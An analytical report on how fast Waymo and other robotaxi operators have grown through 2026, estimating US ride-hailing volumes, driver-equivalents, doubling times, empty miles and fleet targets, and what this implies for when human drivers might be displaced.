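# Robotaxi fleet growth and the displacement of ride-hailing drivers: Waymo's expansion rate and what it implies for timelines

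## Robotaxis, ride-hailing and what replacing drivers would mean

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in August 2023 to 500,000 a week in March 2026. Most Americans who book a car by phone still get a human driver, through Uber or Lyft, and a million or more people do some of that driving. How soon could Waymo replace them?

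Some observers expect robotaxis to replace ride-hailing drivers within a decade. Whether they are right depends on how many cars the robotaxi companies can build, where governments let them run, how many riders choose them, and how many of those riders would otherwise have paid a human driver. It depends just as much on what "replace" means, because drivers could lose most of their rides, their hours, their hourly pay or their livelihood at different times.

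### How a robotaxi trip works

The rider enters a destination in an app and sees a price. Software picks a nearby car, which drives to the pick-up point with nobody aboard. The rider unlocks the car with a phone, gets in and presses a button to start. The car's software does all the steering and braking, using a detailed map prepared in advance and data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). After the drop-off, the car goes to its next rider, waits, or returns to a depot for charging and cleaning.

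Sometimes the software cannot decide what to do, for instance when roadworks block a lane. The car then slows or stops and requests remote assistance. A staff member in an office looks at the camera images and gives advice, and the car continues to drive itself. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 4 of these stops per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, so one person can look after many cars.

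A robotaxi picks up and drops off only inside its service area, a zone the company maps. In September 2026, Waymo ran in 13 metropolitan areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German-language post citing Bloomberg, put Houston's zone at about 130 square kilometres (50 square miles) and Phoenix's at more than 900 (about 350 square miles). The zones grow in jumps. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Human drivers will cross the edge of a zone, so longer trips to outlying places stay with them until the zone reaches those places.

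In most cities riders book through Waymo's own app. In Austin and Atlanta they book through Uber's, and Uber's software sends either a Waymo car or a human driver. By Herger's figures, those two cities have at least 500 of Waymo's 3,600 or more cars. Drivers elsewhere lose a trip when a rider opens Waymo's app instead of Uber's, while in a mixed network like Austin's or Atlanta's, Uber decides which trips human drivers get.

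### How ride-hailing pays its drivers

Uber and Lyft are platforms, companies whose apps match riders with cars and set the fare. Their drivers are usually self-employed. They use their own cars, pay for fuel, repairs and insurance, and earn money by the trip. The platform keeps a fee. According to Wikipedia's *Uber*, the company's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 29.9% of what customers paid for rides. This is only a rough guide to the fee, because customers' payments also include taxes and tolls.

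Ride-hailing drivers log on and off when they choose, and accept or refuse the trips the app offers. Time spent waiting for a request generally earns nothing, so hourly pay depends on both the fare and the number of trips a driver completes in an hour. If requests become scarcer, hourly pay falls even if the rate per trip stays the same.

Many ride-hailing drivers quit within their first year, according to *Uber's Conundrum*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review. The workforce can therefore shrink without dismissals if fewer people sign up to replace those who leave. This kind of decline is hard to see because there are no redundancy notices to count.

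### The size of the market

Public counts of US rides are old. Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report* gives 770 million US trips for 2021 and 1.1 billion for 2022, with the 2022 total equal to about 21 million a week. That was below the 1.3 billion trips in 2018 reported in Newcomer and Chapman (2019), *Uber Reports 3,000 Sexual Assault Claims Last Year*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, was still relying on the 2021 and 2022 totals in July 2026, in *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026). Uber has about three-quarters of the US market and Lyft most of the rest, so the whole market was about 28 million rides a week in 2022.

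It is certainly larger now. Robonomics' *Waymo Update* (2025), a newsletter item, put Uber's US rides at 2 to 3 billion a year without showing how it was calculated. Adding Lyft's quarter of the market brings that to between 51 and 77 million rides a week. As a rough check, Lyft took $5.6 billion in gross bookings (everything riders paid) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026). If the average ride cost $20, Lyft gave about 21 million rides a week. Some of those were outside the US, but the figure still favours the upper half of the range. An estimate of 50 to 75 million US rides a week seems fair, which would make Waymo's 500,000 between 0.7% and 1% of the total.

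Uber counted 4.1 billion trips worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up 16% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. That is about 312 million trips a week. The figure overstates Uber's rides because it includes food and parcel deliveries and counts each paying customer in a shared car separately, according to Statista's *Quarterly number of Uber mobility trips worldwide*. It also leaves out all other platforms, including Didi, the largest in China.

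Driver counts need even more care because they usually include everyone who worked at all in a given period. Uber had 8.8 million drivers and couriers worldwide in mid-2025 and told investors it had 9.4 million a quarter later. Wikipedia's more recent figure is about 10 million. Those 10 million handle some 42 million trips and deliveries a day, or roughly four each. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Uber paid out $20.8 billion, including tips, in the second quarter of 2025. That is an average of about $2,400 for each of the 8.8 million people. Low wages in some countries pull the average down, as do the many people who log on for a few evenings a month.

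The available head counts for the US alone are weak. Notta's *How Many Uber Drivers in USA 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, estimates about 1 million active Uber drivers, 209,000 of them in California. Robonomics estimates 1.4 million. Many also drive for Lyft, so adding the two companies' lists would count them twice.

### Waymo's rides as driver-equivalents

Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week, or 26 million a year. In *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber*, Pueyo assumed that a full-time Uber driver gives about 4,000 rides a year. At that rate, it would take 6,500 full-time drivers to give as many rides as Waymo.

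Pueyo did not say where the 4,000 came from, but it equals two rides an hour, 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. A New York simulation described in UCLA Anderson Review gives that figure some support. The researchers, Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, used 1.1 million trips taken between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020, or about 25,000 trips an hour. In their model, 13,000 human-driven cars served 93% of requests. If the model used the full set of trips, each car gave about 1.8 rides an hour, or 3,600 over a 2,000-hour year. Drivers in a spread-out suburb would manage fewer, because New York at midday is a dense market.

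Trip length suggests that the average full-time driver in the US completes fewer than Pueyo's 4,000 rides a year. Uber's US trips averaged 9.4 miles in 2022, so 4,000 of them would cover about 37,500 miles. At 25 miles an hour, that takes 1,500 hours, leaving only 500 hours of a 2,000-hour year for reaching riders and waiting for them. A national figure nearer 3,000 looks more realistic. Waymo's rides are shorter, averaging 4.25 miles with a passenger aboard in California according to Hubbard, and a driver doing only trips like those might reach 5,000 a year. At 3,000 to 5,000 rides per driver, Waymo's volume equals the work of between 5,200 and 8,700 full-time drivers. Pueyo's 4,000 is a reasonable middle estimate.

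Waymo's rides are concentrated in California, where the state regulator recorded about 357,000 a week in September 2026, according to Hubbard. That is some 4,600 driver-equivalents. The same data make the 4 million trips a month in Herger's headline look doubtful. Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in California that month, so roughly 1,600 cars elsewhere would have had to provide the other 2.5 million. That would be more than 50 rides per car per day, about twice the Californian rate. The figure of half a million rides a week is much safer.

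At 4,000 rides a year each, the whole US market would need between 650,000 and 1 million full-time drivers, so Waymo's 6,500 driver-equivalents are again 1% or less. That figure measures how much driving robotaxis do, not how many jobs are lost. Few people on the apps work full time, and at the worldwide average of about 1,500 trips a year, deliveries included, it would take some 17,000 people to provide the same rides. But only part of that driving replaces human drivers' work, because some Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. Pueyo himself notes that robotaxis lead people to take more rides.

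### Four things replacement can mean

In the simplest sense, replacing ride-hailing drivers would mean that robotaxis provide most rides. The US market is 50 to 75 million rides a week, so half would be 25 to 38 million, or 50 to 75 times Waymo's volume in March 2026.

Replacement can also mean that human drivers work fewer hours in total. This depends on the growth of the market as well as on robotaxis. As long as people take more rides each year, robotaxis can gain share while human drivers stay as busy as before. Suppose, purely to illustrate, that Americans take 60 million rides a week, that the total grows 5% a year, and that robotaxi rides double every year from 500,000 without ever slowing:

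| Year | All rides a week (millions) | Robotaxi rides | Human-driven rides | Robotaxi share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 0.5 | 59.5 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 63.0 | 1 | 62.0 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.2 | 2 | 64.2 | 3% |
| 3 | 69.5 | 4 | 65.5 | 6% |
| 4 | 72.9 | 8 | 64.9 | 11% |
| 5 | 76.6 | 16 | 60.6 | 21% |
| 6 | 80.4 | 32 | 48.4 | 40% |
| 7 | 84.4 | 64 | 20.4 | 76% |

Human drivers have more work in year 5 than at the start, even though robotaxis already provide a fifth of all rides. By year 7, they have lost two-thirds of that work. Slower robotaxi growth would delay and soften the drop, but it would come sooner if the market stopped growing.

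A third possibility is that pay per hour falls. Suppose 100 drivers share 200 trips an hour. If robotaxis take 20 of those trips and every driver stays logged on, each driver's trips fall from 2 an hour to 1.8, and hourly pay falls 10%. If ten drivers leave, the other 90 are back at 2 trips an hour and their old pay. The same loss of trips therefore lowers hourly pay when drivers are slow to leave and reduces total hours worked when they leave quickly. A report of falling income is ambiguous unless it separates the two. For example, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites the data firm Gridwise's finding that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, which could happen even if hourly pay held steady.

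Last, replacement can mean that few people can still make a living from driving. This happens sooner than the fall in fares suggests, because the cost of running a car doesn't fall with them. A driver who takes in $1,000 a week and spends $350 on the car keeps $650. If fares drop by 10%, the driver keeps $550, which is 15% less. People who depend on the work would feel that first. Someone who drives on Friday nights for extra money might carry on for years, so the number of drivers on the app could stay steady long after full-time driving stopped providing a living.

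This could happen even before there are enough robotaxis to meet demand. In the New York simulation, the platform gave robotaxis priority and human drivers earned less. Drivers quit faster than new robotaxis arrived, so more riders could not get a car. Once service fell below a set level, the platform began to favour human drivers again to keep them from leaving.

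## How fast Waymo has grown

Waymo announces its weekly ride total every few months, usually when the total passes a round number, and the growth figures people quote come from these announcements. They show very fast growth up to March 2026 and little growth since. Counts of Waymo's cars and the ride data it must file in California show the slowdown in more detail.

### Paid rides per week

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in August 2023 and 50,000 in May 2024. Oh's figures in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* start with the May 2024 number. Three months later the company announced 100,000. *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone* (Mathews, 2024) noted that Waymo had just opened fully in San Francisco and was starting gradually in Los Angeles, where more than 150,000 people were on the waiting list. Waymo then had far more would-be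 riders than it could carry.

Alphabet reported 250,000 rides a week for April 2025. This fits Waymo's year-end blog post, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), which dates the first months with over 1 million rides to that spring. According to the post, Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total and an average of 288,000 a week. In March 2026, Waymo posted on X that it had reached 500,000 a week. A month later, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that rides had passed that mark, "doubling in less than a year".

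| Date | Paid rides a week | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 10,000 | Waymo |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Waymo |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | Waymo |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Alphabet |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | A leaked investor letter |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | Waymo |
| July 2026 | "Past 500,000" | Alphabet |

Waymo's reported weekly rides fell from 450,000 in December to about 400,000 in February. *Waymo Robotaxi Surges to 450,000 Weekly Paid Rides* (McKanna, 2025) reported the December figure, which came from the leaked letter. The February figure came from a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal reprinted. Waymo's wording may explain the gap. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) says the company claimed "more than 400,000" weekly rides in February, which is consistent with a true figure of 450,000. The letter may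 also have described an unusually busy week.

The calculated growth rate depends heavily on the starting figure. At the pace from 450,000 in December to 500,000 in March, rides would double in about 20 months. At the pace from 400,000 in February to 500,000 in March, they would double in three to five months. Both results are unreliable because the intervals are short and the numbers are rounded, so growth rates for Waymo are meaningful only over periods of several months.

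Waymo has not announced a higher milestone since March. On its July earnings call, Alphabet again reported more than 500,000 weekly rides, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), a regularly updated page whose author worked at Waymo in 2019 and 2020. Pichai's published remarks from that call, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), give no weekly ride figure. On October 30, Hong was still using the February number. FutureSearch interprets the repeated milestone as a sign of a flat quarter, and the California data support that interpretation.

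Waymo was probably giving between 500,000 and 600,000 rides a week nationally in early autumn. In April it gave about 330,000 a week in California, which leaves 170,000 for the rest of the country if the total was 500,000. By September, California was up to 357,000. The national total would then have been about 527,000 if the other states had not grown, or about 585,000 if they had grown by a third, helped by several new cities. FutureSearch assigns California roughly three-quarters of the rides, rather than the two-thirds these numbers imply, which would make the total lower.

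Alphabet's accounts don't show how fast Waymo's revenue has grown. Waymo belongs to a division called Other Bets, whose revenue was $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, only 8% more than a year earlier, Hong reports. But the division's accounts stopped including the health company Verily early in the year, and the loss of Verily's revenue obscures any growth at Waymo. FutureSearch estimates Waymo's own ride revenue at roughly $130 million a quarter, or about $20 a ride at 6.5 million rides a quarter.

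### Cars in service

Waymo rarely says how many cars it has, and the most exact counts come from recalls. A company that finds a safety defect must tell the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how many vehicles may have it. Waymo's recalls are software updates that go to nearly every car, so the number in the filing is close to the size of the whole fleet. A December 2025 recall over the cars' behaviour near school buses covered 3,067 cars. Waymo filed two more in May and June 2026, over flooded roads and construction zones, and the June filing covered 3,871 cars.

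Recall counts are somewhat higher than the number of cars carrying riders, because they include cars under repair and cars being tested in cities where Waymo has not opened service. FutureSearch calculates that 500,000 rides a week take about 3,600 active cars.

The only fleet figures for the autumn come from press reports. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* on the news site Semafor, reported a fleet of 4,000 cars in October. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, reported 4,000 to 4,500.

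| Date | Cars | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 1,500 | Waymo |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Recall filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Recall filing |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 | DiMauro |

From May to December 2025, the fleet grew by about 220 cars a month and doubled in seven months. From December to June it grew by about 130 a month, and at that percentage growth rate it would take 18 months to double. FutureSearch cites a Business Insider report that Waymo had been adding 265 to 300 cars a month. That is consistent with the recall filings for the first half of 2026 only if Waymo retired 800 or more older cars in those six months.

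Rides have also grown more slowly than the fleet. In spring 2025, Waymo provided 250,000 rides a week with 1,500 cars, or about 24 rides per car per day. That fell to between 19 and 21 in December, depending on which ride count is right, and to about 18 by June 2026. The recall filings slightly overstate the active fleet, which exaggerates the fall, but Waymo had 2.6 times as many cars in June 2026 as in May 2025 and about twice as many rides.

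Part of the reason is where the new cars went. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reprints the estimates that Bloomberg compiled for each city at the start of September:

| City or region | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin (through Uber) | More than 300 | 150 |
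| Atlanta (through Uber) | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 60 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | More than 60 |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | Dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | Dozens | 50 |

That adds up to at least 3,800 cars, more than half of them in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February and 15 cities by mid-September, when it opened in Las Vegas. The eight cities in the table that joined after February had only about 500 cars between them, so the number of cities is a misleading measure of Waymo's growth in 2026.

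Waymo's cars also seem to give fewer rides outside California. In September, a little over 2,100 cars in California gave about 51,000 rides a day, or roughly 24 each. The 1,600 or so cars elsewhere would have given about 15 each per day if they were still handling the 170,000 weekly rides estimated for April. The gap may be smaller, because most of Bloomberg's figures are minimums and rides in the other states have probably grown. But if cars in new cities start out giving fewer rides, total rides will grow more slowly than the fleet as Waymo adds cars there, at least for the first year or two.

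### Miles driven

Alphabet and Waymo also announce the total distance the cars have driven without a human driver. It was 171 million miles at the end of 2025, according to Oh. In October 2026 Pichai said it had passed 300 million, according to the Chinese news item *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026). If both figures measure the same thing, Waymo's cars drove about 130 million miles in ten months, or about 3 million a week.

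Cumulative mileage is the least useful series for judging growth, because it rises even in weeks when the service shrinks and it includes miles with nobody in the car. In California, those empty miles rose sharply during 2026, so distance grew much faster than rides.

### What the California filings show

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides in the state, requires Waymo to report every quarter the number of driverless rides in each month, the miles its cars drove, and how many of those miles had a passenger aboard. The filings also cover collisions and requests for remote assistance. The CPUC publishes the data some weeks after the quarter ends. Waymo has to file in bad months as well as good ones, so the filings are the best continuous record of its business. They cover about two-thirds of the company's rides.

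Hubbard, who writes the newsletter The Driverless Digest, found that Waymo's growth was already slowing in the first quarter of 2026. Rides then fell from 47,205 a day in April to 44,964 in June, according to FutureSearch, and July and August were weaker still. In September, rides reached a monthly record of 1,528,823, up 50% from September 2025.

| Period | California rides a week |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 238,000 |
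| April 2026 | 330,400 |
| June 2026 | About 315,000 |
| July and August 2026 | About 288,000 |
| September 2026 | About 357,000 |

The dip coincides with a pause in freeway rides that began in May and ended in late July. Without freeways, a robotaxi takes much longer to cross a large city, so some riders will choose a human driver. Rides rose 24% from the July–August average to September as freeway access returned, which is good evidence that the pause hurt ridership. But the pause can't explain the whole slowdown, because growth was already slowing before May.

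The September record also looks less impressive compared with April than with a year earlier, because it was only 8% above April's weekly rate even though Waymo had added cars in the five months between. Over the whole third quarter, Waymo provided 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the second.

Rides in the third quarter were up 53% from a year earlier, but protests in Los Angeles had held ridership down in the summer of 2025. Hubbard therefore treats September's 50% increase as the fairer figure, since the effect of the protests had passed by September 2025.

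The average trip grew from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. Freeways were open for only part of that time, so Hubbard suspects that airport trips and a larger service area contributed too.

Waymo's filing also covers more territory, up from 1,796 census tracts (neighbourhood-sized areas) in five counties to 6,298 in 18. The CPUC decided in August to let Waymo expand across those 18 counties, but Waymo may not have been carrying riders in all of them. The published data do not include the number of rides in each tract, so outsiders cannot tell how much of September's increase came from new areas and how much from people in San Francisco and Los Angeles riding more often.

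### Empty miles

In the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Combining Hubbard's totals and percentage changes gives the following picture:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
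| Average distance with a rider | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |

The cars drove about 5 million more miles than in the previous quarter, and more than 4 million of those additional miles were empty. The share of miles with a passenger had previously risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, according to an earlier analysis by Matthew Raifman. In the third quarter it was 52%, reversing about half of that gain.

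Empty miles include trips to pick up riders who have booked and miles with no ride assigned. Miles with no ride assigned rose 50% in a single quarter, which suggests that most of the increase in empty miles came from cars between bookings.

Hubbard offers three possible causes. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained riders, leaving more of them to circulate during the weak summer. It may have been sending cars into new areas before opening them. Or the gradual return to freeways may have temporarily left cars in the wrong places.

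Each explanation has some support. Demand dropped in July and August. Waymo opened San Diego at the start of September, and Lambert reported that the areas it added in late October included parts of Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area. Cars preparing those areas would have driven empty miles in the third quarter. Freeways reopened during the same weeks.

A surplus of cars is unlikely to be the full explanation. Waymo's miles in California rose 18% in three months, while its national fleet grew 3% to 16% from June to October, depending on which October estimate is right. Unless Waymo concentrated its new cars in California, the average car there was probably driving more miles.

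Nobody outside the company can separate these three causes with the published data, because they all add to the same total of miles with no ride assigned. Empty miles by place would show whether the cars were in zones about to open. Empty miles by month, compared with the number of cars on the road, would show whether the problem eased when riders came back in September. Hubbard's figures cover the whole quarter, so they could combine a bad July with a much better September. The fourth-quarter filing may help, although Waymo stopped freeway rides again in November, which will make the comparison less clear.

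How quickly Waymo can grow depends partly on why its cars drive empty miles. Cars preparing a new zone should start carrying riders once it opens. But if Waymo has too many cars for its riders, adding more will do little for the ride count until prices fall or more people want rides.

Empty driving costs money. Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in California during the quarter. They helped 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, but because the cars drove farther for each ride, the rate rose from about 3.3 to 4 times per 100 rides. Waymo needed more staff help to provide the same number of rides, even though its software got no worse.

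### Doubling times

A doubling time, the number of months a quantity takes to double, makes it possible to compare growth at different sizes. Waymo's has lengthened almost throughout:

| Period | Rides a week | Doubling time | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to May 2024 | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 4 months | 4,400 |
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3 months | 16,700 |
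| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | About 6 months | 18,800 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months | 22,700 |
| September 2025 to September 2026, California only | 238,000 to 357,000 | About 20 months | 9,900 |

From August 2023 to March 2026, Waymo's rides doubled every five and a half months on average. That average doesn't describe any recent period well because it depends heavily on the first year, when Waymo was growing from a very small number of rides.

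The last column shows that Waymo added between 17,000 and 23,000 weekly rides each month from May 2024 to March 2026, and that these additions grew only slowly. Growth was therefore closer to linear than exponential, which is what a company would produce by opening cities and adding cars at a fairly steady pace. The doubling time gets longer because the same monthly addition is a smaller share of a larger total.

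The California row is not directly comparable with the others. It leaves out every new city in other states, and California includes Waymo's largest and most developed markets, so national growth over the same year was probably faster. The row also averages two very different periods. From September 2025 to April 2026, California rides grew at a rate that would double them in about 15 months. From April to September 2026, doubling at the observed rate would take nearly four years. The freeway pause explains part of that slowdown, and a single good quarter could shorten the doubling time again. The 15-month figure is more informative because it predates the pause and was already longer than the national figure of 11 months.

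### Waymo's targets

Waymo plans to grow much faster, and said in a post at the end of 2025 that it was on a path to 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. Tekedra Mawakana, one of its two chief executives, repeated the target in a February interview carried by Claims Journal, saying the company would pass 1 million.

This required rides to double about every seven and a half months from the 400,000 Waymo was then giving, compared with the 11 months it took to go from 250,000 to 500,000. That was ambitious but not absurd. It became very hard after a flat spring and summer. September's volume was between 500,000 and 600,000, so rides would have had to rise by at least two-thirds in three months.

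Waymo's fleet is also too small to reach 1 million weekly rides by the end of the year. FutureSearch calculates that this would take about 7,200 cars at 20 rides a day each, and Waymo had about 4,000 in October. In late November, after the second freeway pause, the firm cut its central year-end forecast from 770,000 weekly rides to 650,000 and gave Waymo a one-in-14 chance of reaching a million, which still looks too high.

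DiMauro reported in October that Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) also gives an intermediate target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The reports rely on unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Going from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months means doubling the fleet about every six months. Waymo came close to that rate in 2025, when it went from 1,500 cars to 3,067 in seven months. But that doubling added about 1,600 cars, while the plan calls for adding 16,000, or more than 1,100 a month.

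The first step, reaching 8,000 cars by the end of December, is the steepest. Waymo would have to add 4,000 cars in about ten weeks, after adding about 130 a month in the first half of the year. According to FutureSearch, observers counted roughly 950 of its new Ojai cars at its Arizona plant in August, which could supply about a quarter of the increase.

If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars, they would give almost 3.4 million rides a week at California's rate of 24 rides per car per day. At the 15 a day estimated for the other states, where much of the expansion is planned, they would give 2.1 million.

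## How fast other robotaxi fleets have grown

Several other robotaxi companies kept growing quickly in 2026 while Waymo slowed. At the end of 2025, the world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in around 20 cities, more than double the number a year earlier, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric cars. Waymo had 3,067 of these, so other companies ran about 5,000, mostly in China.

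### Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide

Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi operator, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). It had reached 30 cities by October 2026, up from 22 a year earlier. The 30 include London and Hong Kong, where the cars are still being tested (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's third-quarter results).

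Apollo Go has expanded to more cities, but the total distance its cars drive each quarter doesn't seem to have grown. They covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about 37 million a quarter over the year to October 2026. That average comes from Baidu's running totals of more than 240 million kilometres in October 2025 and more than 390 million a year later. In October 2025, Baidu also reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, as many as Waymo had given that April. Its latest results include no such total, only local gains such as a 170% rise in driverless rides in Shenzhen in one quarter.

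Baidu's results don't include a fleet size either, but the distance driven gives a rough estimate. If each Apollo Go car drove about 230 kilometres a day, as Waymo's did in the spring, the fleet would have about 1,600 cars. With slower traffic or more idle time, it would be larger, perhaps as many as 3,000.

The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, 2026, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It had reported 961 in November 2025, so its fleet doubled about every seven months. Its third-quarter fare revenue was almost five times that of a year earlier. Pony.ai wants 3,500 cars by the end of the year, so it would have to add about 240 a month, up from about 180 since November 2025.

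WeRide, its closest rival, had more than 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July, according to 虎嗅's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). By the end of October it had more than 2,300, according to WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). At that pace its fleet doubles in about nine months. WeRide's advertised total of 4,100 autonomous vehicles includes buses and street sweepers. About 600 of the robotaxis are in the Middle East, mainly in Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

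WeRide's accounts suggest many of its Chinese cars carry few paying riders. The company reported 21 rides per car per day in China. Its robotaxi revenue was a little over 100 million yuan in the quarter, and more than 90% of that came from abroad, which leaves about 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) for China. On July 31 it had roughly 1,400 cars outside the Middle East. If each had given 21 rides a day all quarter, WeRide would have earned less than 4 yuan, or about 55 US cents, per ride. Fares are unlikely to be that low, so either many of the cars were testing or idle, or WeRide's partners kept most of the fares.

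Chinese robotaxis are cheap to build. Baidu announced in 2025 that its RT6 cost less than $30,000 to make, while the IEA puts a Waymo car at about $70,000. Pony.ai has cut the cost of the sensors and computers in its newest cars by 70%, 虎嗅 reports, and insuring one costs it about 40% as much as insuring a human-driven taxi.

City governments limit how fast these cheap cars can spread, because they decide where robotaxis may run. Pony.ai had two separate zones in Guangzhou until a licence it obtained in April 2026 let it cover more of the centre. The zones now form a single area of more than 1,000 square kilometres (390 square miles). In Shanghai the company added cars after the authorities licensed them, so permits there may limit the number of cars as well as the area.

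The operators are also expanding abroad, where partners buy the cars and the Chinese company supplies the technology. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026) reports that Uber and other partners have committed to deploying more than 4,000 Pony.ai cars, but Pony.ai told investors that these deals were still under negotiation. The services already open are small. Pony.ai gave only a few thousand rides in Zagreb, Croatia, between April and October. WeRide plans to open in Madrid with Uber by the end of 2026 (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*), but the licence it received in September covers testing.

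### Tesla

Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with an employee aboard to monitor the driving. It first ran cars without a monitor in January 2026, and by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without one (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In early December, Tesla offered rides with no employee in the car in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver.

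Tesla publishes a running total of the miles its cars have driven with nobody supervising from inside:

| Date in 2026 | Unsupervised miles since the start |
|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 |
| September 3 | 1 million |
| September 30 | About 2 million |
| October 21 | More than 3.3 million |
| December 2 | 10 million, possibly including supervised miles |

Tesla's total unsupervised robotaxi miles doubled about every four weeks. Waymo's paid rides took three months to double even at their fastest, but Tesla started from almost nothing and already had a car factory. The July and September figures for Tesla come from Fox Business (*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), Dow (2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and 苏 (2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

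The December figure is harder to interpret because, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla did not say whether it included supervised driving. If the figure excludes supervised driving, Tesla's cars must have averaged about 1.1 million miles a week from late October, twice their best week up to then. That is possible, because the number of Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas more than doubled over the same six weeks.

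Tesla was still far behind Waymo in October. Its cars drove 558,000 unsupervised miles in its best week, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average of 3.9 million in the second quarter, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared victory based on Austin, where he compared Tesla's 438,000 miles in that record week with Waymo's second-quarter weekly average of 406,000. Nearly four-fifths of Tesla's unsupervised driving that week was in Austin, so its service in other cities was still thin.

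On September 3, Tesla began giving rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas that day and 1,224 by December 4, when it also had 734 Model Ys on the state's list of driverless vehicles. It began Cybercab rides in Dallas in November and plans to start them in Miami on December 10.

A registered car may not be carrying riders. Waymo had 1,297 cars registered in Texas in November, but Bloomberg's city estimates from two months earlier suggested only about 500 were in service there. Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis registered in Texas alone, while a crowd-sourced count cited by Kothari found just over 1,300 across all locations. The crowd-sourced count is probably closer to the number in use.

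Tesla may also be able to grow with its customers' money. It now sells the Cybercab to selected buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software (Sinkewicz 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*), and says owners will be able to add their cars to its network in 2027. Its Texas plant has equipment to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, 苏 reports, though Tesla has put only a tiny fraction of that number on the road.

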